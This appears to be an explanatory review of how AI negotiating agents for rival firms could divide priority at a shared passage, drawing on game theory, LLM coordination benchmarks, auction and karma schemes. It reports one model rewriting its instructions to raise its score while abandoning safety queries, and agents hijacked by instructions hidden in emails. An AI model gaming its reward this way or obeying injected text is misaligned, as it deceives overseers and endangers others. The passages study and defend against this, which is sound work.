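The firms may prefer to leave the bargaining to software agents. A's firm could let one agent buy turns from B's firm, up to a price limit, and B's firm could let another sell them. Many such agents now run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary words.

This would work only if the agents can find an agreement, follow it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and have it accepted by their firms. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others, since two agents may quickly agree on a deal that one of them then breaks. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the other two. No known study directly tests whether agents for rival principals can divide a safety duty and then carry it out, so the evidence comes mostly from games, simulated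 traffic and a market in second-hand goods.

### Fair-minded agents that cannot agree

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) showed that well-intentioned agents can fail to agree when they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose two companies separately train their agents to be fair, but one takes fairness to mean the highest total payoff and the other the most equal split. Both ideas are reasonable, but when the agents meet, each expects the other to give way.

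Their simplest example is Bach or Stravinsky, a game called Battle of the Sexes in older papers. Two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximising the total payoff means choosing Bach, equalising the payoffs means choosing Stravinsky, and Nash's bargaining solution is to toss a coin between the two.

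Stastny and colleagues then paired agents that had never trained together. These pairs usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so. When there were several ways to cooperate and the players preferred different ones, the pairs did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared an idea of fairness, and much worse if they didn't. In one game, agents sometimes mistook their partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

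At the passage, this kind of disagreement would cause crashes. Suppose A's firm believes in equal turns, while B's firm believes in equal gains, which would let A go first in only 40% of meetings. Over ten meetings, A claims five turns and B claims six, so they crash at least once. A single crash cuts the average payoff of A's firm from 3 to 0.4 and leaves B's firm with nothing, although their ideas of fairness differ by only one turn in ten. If the firms swapped ideas, A would claim four turns and B five, and they would only waste a turn.

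As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent its own list of acceptable principles. If an agent noticed that the other was following a different principle rather than cheating, it picked again from its own list. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. The drawback is that an agent with a long list ends up following the principle of an agent with a short one. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which the two firms might keep secret.

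### Who accepts the smaller share

Language models also struggle with this kind of game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Akata and colleagues had three GPT models play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly. People who play it many times tend to take turns. GPT-4 did poorly with a partner that took turns, and against GPT-3.5 it mostly chose its own preferred option. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), coordination improved significantly when models were prompted to predict their partner's move before choosing their own, a method called SCoT.

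Results with later models vary. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated game, GPT-4o did so moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages between agents consistently improved coordination in another game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, but tended to reduce it in Battle of the Sexes.

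The largest of these tests, *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 1,535 stories about serious risks, each structured as a simple game. Each model played once against itself, with no messages between the copies. In the Battle of the Sexes stories, the two copies chose the same option 47% of the time, slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so 68% of the time and the worst, GPT-5 Nano, 23%. Across all the games, pairs of different models did 6 percentage points worse on average than a model playing itself.

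The models did better in Chicken, where both players yielded in 77% of cases. *GT-HarmBench* counts this as success, but at the passage it would be a deadlock. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026) found a similar tendency. Its models typically yielded 90% of the time in Chicken, and usually every time once they learned the other player was similar to them. Two robots that each yielded 90% of the time would both wait at 81% of their meetings, and two that always yielded would never get through.

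Cobben and colleagues also added agreements to the stories. In Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the players had exchanged messages and to 38% when they had a contract, because models that were told the other player would swerve often went straight. When both players agree to yield, each is reassured that going is safe, but when only B agrees to wait, only A is reassured. This is another reason to make the duty at the passage asymmetric.

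### Following a rule that someone else has chosen

Agents reach agreement much more easily when someone gives them an asymmetric rule. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested five models on an old computer science puzzle. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, no forks are left and nobody can eat.

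When the agents acted simultaneously and could not talk, between 25% (GPT-5.2) and 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of runs ended in deadlock. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%. The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini, the worst performer:

| Change | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
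| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered agents left | 0% |
| Agents sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so a true rate of up to about 16% could still produce a zero. Still, the improvement is large, and one sentence about left and right worked as well as three rounds of discussion. The philosophers were not acting for rival principals, and neither side of the rule put the agent that followed it at a disadvantage.

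Groups of agents can also develop their own rule. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025), 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. A match raised both agents' scores, and a mismatch lowered them. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus.

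Agents that always used another letter could convert the rest of the group if there were enough of them, and the number needed depended on the model and the letter. A company with a large fleet might spread its priority rule to other companies' robots in the same way. But because both agents in a pair always received the same reward, the experiment does not show whether westbound robots would adopt a rule that made them wait.

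### Cars that negotiate in words

Several groups have built simulated cars that decide who goes first by sending each other sentences. In *AgentsCoDriver* (2024), a car going straight tells a car already turning in the junction that it will slow down. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) argues that words can carry facts that fixed message formats leave out, such as why a car is yielding or that its fragile cargo prevents hard braking.

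The cars in *CoLMDriver* (2025) negotiate until they reach a consensus, which a language model scores. But their instructions already determine much of the outcome, since cars turning left must yield to those going straight or turning right, and vehicles in an emergency go first. Each car is also instructed to seek safety and efficiency for all the vehicles involved, so the cars are cooperating on the details of a given rule rather than bargaining over what the rule should be.

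*A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025) allows more disagreement between the cars. Each car proposes an order of passing that takes account of its own safety and efficiency, and the cars then resolve their differences in small groups. A roadside computer puts the groups in order, which helps to avoid rings in which each car waits for the next. *LIDSA* (2026) replaces the bargaining with one language model that assigns priority to every car approaching the junction.

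A car may still not do what it committed to in its message. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists what such systems still need before deployment, including a shared picture of the road, synchronised timing, a reliable link between a car's messages and its controls, and safety checks.

### Keeping a promise that costs something

Hasan and BusiReddyGari measured how often agents did what they had announced. With three rounds of messages, Gemini's philosophers carried out 76.2% of their stated intentions. This was enough to prevent deadlock, because a philosopher who reaches for the wrong fork usually loses only a little time. The same rate would fall just short at the passage because, as with the traffic light, A does better to stay put if B fails to wait in more than about 23% of cases. Newer models may be more reliable, but a rate that works in one game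 can be too low for a safety duty.

Two experiments from July 2026 come closer to dividing such a duty. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) demonstrates a way to move authority between machines. Two logistics units both relied on an outdated report that a transfer point was ready, and they deadlocked. In a second run, the software gave authority to the first unit once it was close enough to check the point with its own sensors. The controller then held back the second unit, and both transfers succeeded. This was a single demonstration, and the machines had no competing interests.

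In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether agents will give up reward to protect each other. Each of two agents chooses among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query and giving up a reward of 0.35 for its own work. It can then post a warning. The team gets its reward only if both agents choose correctly.

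In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to success, and varied the agent's share of the team's reward. A query was then worth its cost to the agent only if that share exceeded

0.35 + the price of the query.

At a price of 0.10, for example, the agent needed at least 45% of the reward. Below that, the query still benefited the team but not the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the query when its share was just below the threshold and always did when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply, from 0 of 405 decisions to 404 of 405. Claude Opus 4.8 made the query in 46% of the cases where it lost by doing so, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. All the models understood the payoffs almost perfectly, so they differed in their willingness to accept a loss that benefited the team.

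Even Fable 5 was not reliably generous. In the full game, with another language model as its partner, it made the query only 56% of the time when the query was free and 6% when it cost 0.15, and its team never succeeded. A model's willingness to accept a loss in one setting is therefore weak evidence of its willingness in another. The agents had also made no promises, so a firm could learn from these results that some models take on safety work only when they gain from it, but not whether those models would keep an agreement that had become burdensome.

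### What the principals think of the deal

The best evidence about principals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes a market the AI company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. An agent interviewed each employee beforehand, and then the agents negotiated without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

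Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. One agent, however, bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on a median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

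So principals may accept a deal without noticing that a better agent would have got more. If B's agent sold a turn for 4.10 when it could have got 5, B's firm would still earn more than the 4 it would have made by crossing, and might be satisfied. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) therefore compares agents with the best play in theory to tell whether they create value, give it away to the other side, or destroy it by delaying or accepting a deal worse than no deal.

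An agent can also lose the gain by revealing too much. If A's agent reveals that a crossing is worth 6, B's can ask for just under 6. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 test conversations in which the other side presses an agent for information or concessions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a related test of agents that bargain within limits set by their users, reports that prompting and further training both made models in Li and Shi's test leak less but refuse more.

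The employees in Anthropic's market were colleagues trading things they could spare. A firm might be much more wary of an agent that accepted a duty to brake for a competitor's vehicles, especially if the firm would be liable when its own vehicle failed to brake. Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to accept that kind of risk.

### Contracts with payments

An agreement is easier to keep if breaking it would leave the agent that broke it worse off. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among six language models in four games. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Without any of the four methods, all the models defected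 throughout.

A contract can change this by moving money between the players. If a player who defects alone must pay 2 to the other player, the defector keeps 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

Tewolde and colleagues found that such contracts, along with mediators that act for any player who delegates to them, were the most effective of the four. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when partners changed. Robots in a city may rarely meet the same robot twice, so repetition may help them less.

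In the experiment, the software applied every payment automatically. Real firms would need someone to detect violations and collect the money, such as a landlord who holds a deposit from each firm. If B could gain 4 by taking one of A's turns, and the records exposed only half of these violations, the penalty would have to be more than 8 to deter it. A penalty works only on an agent that responds to incentives. It gives B's firm a reason to fix its software, but it does not stop a robot that has misread whose turn it is.

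### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to sustain an agreement without payments. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition of a program equilibrium, which is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

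Tennenholtz's example program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile, because any small difference in the code makes it defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies programs that instead search for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other will cooperate with them. When two such programs meet, both find a proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough. This is surprising because the condition seems circular, with each program cooperating only if it can prove that the other will. But the paper also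 describes the outcomes of such games as often counterintuitive, even when each side can see everything about the other.

The idea is harder to use at the passage, because the punishment there is a crash. Suppose the firms agree on equal turns and each submits the agreed program. If A's program waits whenever it finds unfamiliar code, B's firm gains by submitting a program that always goes, which earns 4 per meeting instead of 2. If A's program goes when it finds unfamiliar code, B's firm has a reason to keep to the agreement, but a routine update to one copy could then make both robots enter at once. Mediators face the same choice when only one robot delegates to them. Experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma do not show this problem, because refusing to cooperate only lowers the other player's score and hurts nobody.

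Reading each other's code also doesn't settle what the agents should agree to. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. At the passage, that includes every division of the turns. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that analyse and adapt to each other. A firm would still have to reveal its code and prove that its robot runs it, and a proof about a large neural network may not be feasible.

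The landlord could remove the need for threats by installing a gate that opens only for the robot whose turn it is. Neither robot would have to punish the other or read its code. A gate is practical at a fixed passage but not on the open sea.

### Checking promises while the agent works

Another kind of outside enforcement is a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) presents one such program, ContrAgent. It applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. For example, a contract may require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the command and sends the agent the reason.

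ContrAgent keeps a record, so it can enforce rules about the order and number of actions as well as rules about single actions. It also reports whether the agent broke its guarantee or the assumption failed first, which would matter to two firms arguing over whose robot caused a crash.

The main test used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The written rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

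| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on, but the code is public.

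ContrAgent can check only what passes through the tool calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in emails and other documents to hijack agents. ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18% to 5.3%, and 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful command. Some changed only what the agent wrote in its reply. A promise to negotiate honestly would be just as hard to check this way.

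Blocking also works better for a duty to hold back than for a duty to act. A supervisor can keep B out of the passage by refusing its command to enter, but it can't make the ferry turn by refusing every other command, because the ferry will carry straight on. ContrAgent can tell an agent which action it owes next, but in the healthcare tasks the agent sometimes did not try again after receiving such a message. Recognising the duty is also difficult. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) found in October that 14 models struggled to list all of an agent's obligations in a given situation.

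A supervisor that checks only results can miss that no agent is performing a duty. Malenfant let one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rewrite its own instructions to raise its score. Its team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while its queries about hidden dangers fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, so it no longer needed to check. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A contract that required the queries would have exposed the shortcut before conditions changed.

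ContrAgent supervises one agent at a time, and Xiao and colleagues leave multi-agent contracts to future work. ContrAgent's counters also rely on the surrounding software to report events accurately. At the passage, a supervisor on B could block the command to enter until A reports that it has left, but it would let B in even if that report were wrong.

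## False claims about urgency, value and ability

A false report may come from a faulty sensor or from a firm that gains by it. Suppose the landlord sends whichever robot has the more valuable crossing, and each firm reports its own figure. A's crossing is worth 6 and B's is worth 4, but B's firm reports 7, so the landlord sends B. B's firm gets 4 instead of nothing, and the firms' total falls from 6 to 4.

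A's firm will respond by reporting 8, and both firms will keep raising their figures until they reach the highest one the landlord accepts. The landlord then knows no more than before and has to toss a coin. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) predicts the same on a motorway with priority lanes, where any rule that favours drivers in a hurry will lead every driver to claim to be in the greatest possible hurry.

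A 1980 theorem by Hylland shows how general the problem is. It concerns rules that choose among three or more outcomes without payments. If honesty is always each participant's best strategy under such a rule, and the rule leaves no possible change that would help someone and hurt nobody, then it must amount to picking a participant at random and choosing that participant's favourite outcome.

### Feigned urgency, hidden brakes and racing

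Other principles for choosing who yields create similar temptations to mislead, such as describing every parcel as medicine or making a robot with good brakes seem slow to stop.

Hiding ability can be dangerous. In the earlier example, the lorry could brake at 2 m/s² and the car at 8. They needed a total of 6, so their proportional shares were 1.2 for the lorry and 4.8 for the car. If the car's owner declares only 4, the car's share falls to 4 and the lorry's rises to 2, its maximum. A wet patch under the lorry could then cause a crash that the car's unused braking would have prevented.

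A false claim about value sends the wrong robot through, but exaggerating ability can be worse because it can cause a collision. In the earlier RSS example, the rear car needed a gap of about 63 metres if it was sure to brake at 4 m/s² or harder. If its maker falsely claims 6 m/s², the formula requires only about 41 metres, and the car may hit the one in front if that one brakes hard.

An agent can also win priority by changing the facts instead of lying about them. *Real-Time Distributed Automation Of Road Intersections* (2021) gives each car approaching a junction a score of

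α₁ × speed + α₂ / distance to the junction,

and the higher score goes first. With weights of 1 and 50, for example, a car 50 metres away at 10 metres per second scores 11. A car 60 metres away at 12 metres per second scores about 12.8 and goes ahead of it. *GAMEOPT* (2022) also gives priority to faster and closer cars. This makes sense if the cars would have driven at those speeds anyway, but cars from competing firms would have a reason to speed up as they approached.

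### Charging the winner the loser's bid

The landlord can remove the reason to lie about value by charging for priority. Each firm submits a sealed bid, the higher bidder's robot goes first, and that firm pays the landlord the lower bid. Economists call this a second-price auction.

If both firms bid their true values, A goes, and its firm pays 4 and gains 2. If B's firm bids 7 instead, B goes, but the firm pays 6 for a crossing worth 4 and loses 2. A's firm gains nothing by bidding low, because it pays 4 with any bid above 4 and loses the crossing with any bid below 4. A firm's bid determines whether its robot goes but not the price it pays, so it can do no better than bid its true value, whatever the other firm bids.

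But the money leaves the two firms, which together keep 2 per meeting, compared with 5 if they take turns for free. Both would prefer to take turns. The landlord could solve this by returning a fixed sum to each firm. If each received 2 per meeting, A's firm would end up with 4 and B's with 2, and the landlord would break even. But the landlord would have to set the sum without looking at the firms' bids, or the bids would again affect what each firm receives.

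*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) examines a design in which the manager of a junction keeps the winning bids and sets a minimum price, which rises with demand and has no upper limit. Because the manager keeps the money, they would also have an interest in the outcome.

An auction also doesn't make the loser wait. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that auctions at junctions are safe only if the vehicles that lose accept waiting.

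### Why the loser should not get the payment

Giving A's payment of 4 to B's firm, which has to wait, seems fairer, but it would give the firm some reason to exaggerate, because B's bid would determine what the firm receives. By bidding 5.90 instead of 4, the firm would collect 5.90. It would have to guess A's value, though, because a bid above 6 would win the crossing at a loss.

A's firm would also have a reason to lie, because it could make more by losing. It nets 2 by winning, but if it bid 3.90 and B's firm bid honestly, B would go and A's firm would collect 3.90. The total would fall from 6 to 4 because A's crossing is the more valuable one.

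### A trade that no procedure can guarantee

Suppose B's firm owns the right to go first and A's firm can offer to buy it, but each firm now knows only its own value. In this situation, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the right always ends up with the firm that values it more. The theorem has four conditions:

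- The two values are independent, and each could lie anywhere within a known range. The two ranges overlap.
- Both firms care only about their expected gains.
- Each firm takes part only if, knowing its own value, it does not expect to lose by doing so.
- No outsider contributes money.

The theorem covers every procedure, including auctions, rounds of offers and negotiations between AI agents, however skilled the agents are. Any procedure can be converted into one in which each firm privately reports its value to a coordinator, who then makes the moves the firm would have made. If a firm could gain by lying to the coordinator, its original moves were not its best ones. A proof about honest reports to a coordinator therefore applies to every other procedure.

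Roughly, the seller wants to overstate how much it values the item, and the buyer wants to understate its own valuation. Each must gain enough from the deal to make honesty worthwhile, but the trade does not produce enough for both.

The standard example has both values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let d be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be

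∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best possible procedure makes the trade only when d is at least 1/4. The average gain is the same integral starting from 1/4 instead of 0, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the gain from making every worthwhile trade. The procedure misses 44% of worthwhile trades, the ones with the least to gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen, but only with a subsidy averaging at least 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth.

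One simple procedure does as well as any other. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of their prices. Suppose values at the passage range from 0 to 10, with B's crossing worth 4 and A's worth 6. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, B's firm asks for two thirds of its value plus 2.5, or about 5.17. A's firm offers two thirds of its value plus 0.83, or about 4.83. Because the offer is below the asking price, they make no deal, and B uses the right although A's crossing is worth 2 more.

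A profit-maximizing broker who controlled the trade would do more damage. In the standard example, the broker would allow a trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2, which would cut the average gain to 1/12, half the maximum. A landlord who profits from selling priority may likewise prefer to sell too little of it.

The result does not apply when each value has only a few possible levels. In the earlier hot-lunch example, A's crossing was worth either 10 or 2, and B's was always worth 4. A fixed price of 7 would transfer the right on every lunch day and no other day, even if B's firm could not see what A was carrying.

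### Starting from shared turns

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) is about partners who each start out owning a share of an asset and want it to go to whoever values it most. At the passage, a share of 0.5 could mean that a fair coin would decide which robot goes if they made no deal.

For two partners whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in the same range, a procedure that always gives the asset to the right partner exists if

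r_A² + r_B² ≤ 2/3,

where r_A and r_B are their shares. This holds when each share is between about 0.21 and 0.79. If one partner owns everything, the sum is 1, and the impossibility result returns.

Shared ownership reduces the incentive to exaggerate because a partner may turn out to be either the buyer or the seller. A sole owner can only sell, so it gains by exaggerating how much the asset is worth to it, whereas a half owner that exaggerates may end up buying the other half for more than that half is worth to it.

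A simple auction works if the shares are nearly equal. The higher bidder takes the whole turn and pays the other firm half of the lower bid. If values range from 0 to 10, each firm bids (2v + 10)/3 under the formula that Cramton and colleagues derive, where v is the firm's true value. B's firm bids 6 and A's bids about 7.33, so A goes and its firm pays 3. Both firms exaggerate, but they do so by the same formula, so the robot with the more valuable crossing still goes.

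This auction works only if neither share exceeds 57.7%. If one does, the larger owner needs a payment before the bidding starts, and whoever sets it must know how the firms' values are distributed. All these figures also depend on both firms' values coming from the same distribution, which may not be true if one carries hot lunches and the other stationery. Pommey, in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, adds that the partner with the higher value must have enough cash to buy the other out.

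Coase's conclusion therefore fails when values are private, because the initial right then affects which robot goes and not only which side ends up richer. If B's firm owns every turn, some worthwhile trades will fail whatever procedure the firms use, whereas none need fail if the firms start with equal turns. This is another reason to make equal turns the default, even for firms that intend to trade most of them away.

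The firms should also trade before they toss a coin, because afterwards one firm owns the whole turn. Cramton and colleagues made a similar point about landing slots at busy airports, which the FAA had proposed to allocate by lottery. They suggested holding an auction instead and treating each airline's chance of winning the lottery as its share.

### Credits instead of money

Many people object to selling priority because the rich can buy more of it. Elokda and colleagues note that the economist William Vickrey, a pioneer of auction theory, conceived congestion pricing for New York in 1952, but Manhattan did not start charging drivers until 2025. The peak charge was $9, down from the $15 first proposed.

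Karma schemes replace money with credits that agents cannot buy or sell. An agent spends credits to go first and earns them by yielding. In the version by Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*, two cars that meet each bid part of their balance. The higher bidder goes and pays its bid m to the other, up to the maximum balance K:

winner's new balance = old balance − min(m, K − loser's old balance)

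loser's new balance = min(old balance + m, K)

Suppose K is 12, A has 8 credits and B has 5. If A bids 3 and B bids 1, A goes and gives B 3 credits, so the balances become 5 and 8. The total is always the same. Nobody has to check whether A was really in a hurry, because a bid of 3 leaves it with fewer credits for later meetings.

Censi and colleagues simulated 200 cars, each urgent half the time. A delay counted as a loss of 3 for an urgent car and 0 for any other. Choosing at random which car yields would give an average loss of 1.5 per meeting. A controller that knew every car's urgency could halve this, since it would delay an urgent car only when both cars were urgent. Self-interested cars that cared enough about future meetings were almost as efficient as the controller. Cars that cared only about the present bid everything whenever they were urgent, and did much worse, though still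 better than random choice.

Elokda and colleagues describe a version for many agents. The highest bidders get priority and pay the lowest winning bid, and the system then redistributes the credits. Each agent's balance changes by

− what it pays + its share of everyone's payments.

*CARMA* (2022) proposes a similar scheme for a fast lane on a commuter road. Commuters who do not take part count as having no credits and always use the slow lane.

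Firms that share a power line could use such a scheme to charge their vans. In simulations, *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma* (2026) compares karma with serving vehicles in order of arrival or by earliest deadline. Serving the earliest deadline first gave the shortest average wait, but karma gave the highest average payoff because urgent vehicles waited much less. The comparison assumes that drivers report their deadlines honestly, which karma does not require.

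Karma is good at moving an agent's turns to the days when they matter most to it. At the passage, A could save its credits for lunch days and let B go on the others, which would earn the firms an average of 7 per meeting. But if A's crossing is always worth 6 and B's is always worth 4, neither has a better day to save for, and they end up taking equal turns, which earns an average of 5 per meeting.

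Unequal need is a harder problem. In the equilibrium that Elokda and colleagues analyse, agents with equal rights to a single resource each get the same share of it over time, so a robot that carries medicine every day would get no more turns than one that carries stationery. They defend this by pointing out that if priority went to whoever reported the highest urgency, people whose need is steady but moderate, such as those who always leave home on time, would never get it. A scheme can give the medicine robot a larger share of the redistributed credits, but then someone has to verify that it carries medicine, and firms again have a reason to lie.

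False identities are another weakness of a credit system. If every registered robot receives credits, a firm can gain by registering more robots than it uses. Carlino, Boyles and Stone (2013), in *Auction-based autonomous intersection management*, recommend giving credits to drivers instead of cars, because a wealthy driver could own several cars. Following this advice at the passage would mean giving credits to firms, and the landlord would have to check that no firm had registered as two. A firm with forty busy robots would then receive no more credits than a firm with two, and would object.

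Karma also needs a stable economy. Elokda and colleagues show that an equilibrium may not exist when some agents want only an unpopular resource, because they keep earning more than they spend. A limit on balances can fix this. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) notes that credits may have little value outside the scheme. It proposes that junctions instead treat a car as having arrived slightly earlier or later, depending on its route. In simulations of one road network, this removed up to 71% of the inefficiency caused by selfish route choices. Drivers never have to state how urgent their trips are, but the method does not favour urgent trips.

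### What simulated junction auctions achieved

Carlino and colleagues tested second-price auctions at junctions in four simulated cities. A program in each car bid on the driver's behalf, and drivers further back could add to the bid of the car at the front of their lane. If the front car bid 30 cents and the one behind it added 20, their combined 50 cents would beat a bid of 40 cents from another lane. They would then pay 40 cents between them, split in proportion to their bids, so the front car would pay 24 cents and the other 16.

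The table gives the average trip time in seconds for runs of 30,000 drivers each. With equal votes, every car's bid counts the same and longer queues tend to win. With subsidies, a program boosts certain bids, such as those of cars that have waited a long time.

| City | First come, first served | Equal votes | Auction | Auction with subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4,846 | 4,805 | 4,647 | 4,337 |
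| Baton Rouge | 1,599 | 1,752 | 1,821 | 1,236 |
| San Francisco | 1,883 | 1,878 | 1,596 | 1,573 |
| Seattle | 4,713 | 2,926 | 2,666 | 3,488 |

The auction shortened trips in three cities and lengthened them in Baton Rouge. In Seattle, equal votes achieved 87% of the improvement without any information about what drivers would pay. *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment* (2015) similarly found that much of the benefit of simple auctions came from their randomness, which gave longer queues a larger share of the junction. All the cars in the auction runs used the same bidding program, so the results do not show what would happen if some tried to manipulate the auction.

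In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) tested whether drivers could gain from false bids by simulating a million cars arriving one after another at a four-lane junction. The usual payment rule charges each car for the delay it causes to cars already waiting, which makes honest bidding the best strategy for a fixed group of bidders. But new cars keep arriving and can overtake a low bidder. A high bid is therefore worth more than the rule accounts for, and some drivers could lower their total cost by exaggerating.

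Rey and colleagues corrected this by also charging for the expected delay to cars that have not yet arrived. Drivers then did best on average by telling the truth, but only if the junction's manager knew how often cars arrived in each lane. When the manager used one average rate for lanes with different traffic, drivers in three of the four lanes could again gain by lying. The more accurate calculation took less than a tenth of a second per car with four lanes but more than 1,000 seconds with eight.

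### False reports to traffic lights

Some traffic signals adjust their timing to the positions and speeds that vehicles broadcast. Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, simulated false broadcasts to an existing system of this kind and found that the broadcasts could cause excessive delays. Digital certificates did not prevent this, because a certificate proves which device sent a message but not that the message is true.

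Separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents the false reports from turning conflicting lights green at the same time. The gate suggested earlier for the passage could work the same way. If it admits a robot only when the gate's own sensor shows the passage to be empty, a false claim can make the other firm lose a turn but cannot cause a crash.

Software can also look for implausible reports, but filtering them out may lengthen delays. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks* (2017) compares several sets of rules for spotting vehicles that do not exist. One set reduced delays in most of the traffic conditions tested, but in one condition delays were longer than with no filtering. Another set reduced delays in every condition tested.

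### Checking the claims

A sensor is best for facts that anyone at the passage could observe, such as which robot arrived first or whether B is still inside. But it does not stop robots from racing to arrive first. The landlord could place the sensor further back and calculate when each robot would arrive if it travelled at the speed limit, so that speeding after that point would gain nothing.

Certificates suit facts that change slowly. An inspector can test B's brakes and sign the result, which prevents B's firm from overstating how well they work. The test is less useful against a firm that understates its robot's braking. If B decelerates at 5 m/s², the inspector knows that it can brake at least that hard, but not whether it could brake harder. Certificates therefore work better for enforcing a minimum standard than for finding out which robot brakes better. They also go out of date as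 brakes wear or loads change.

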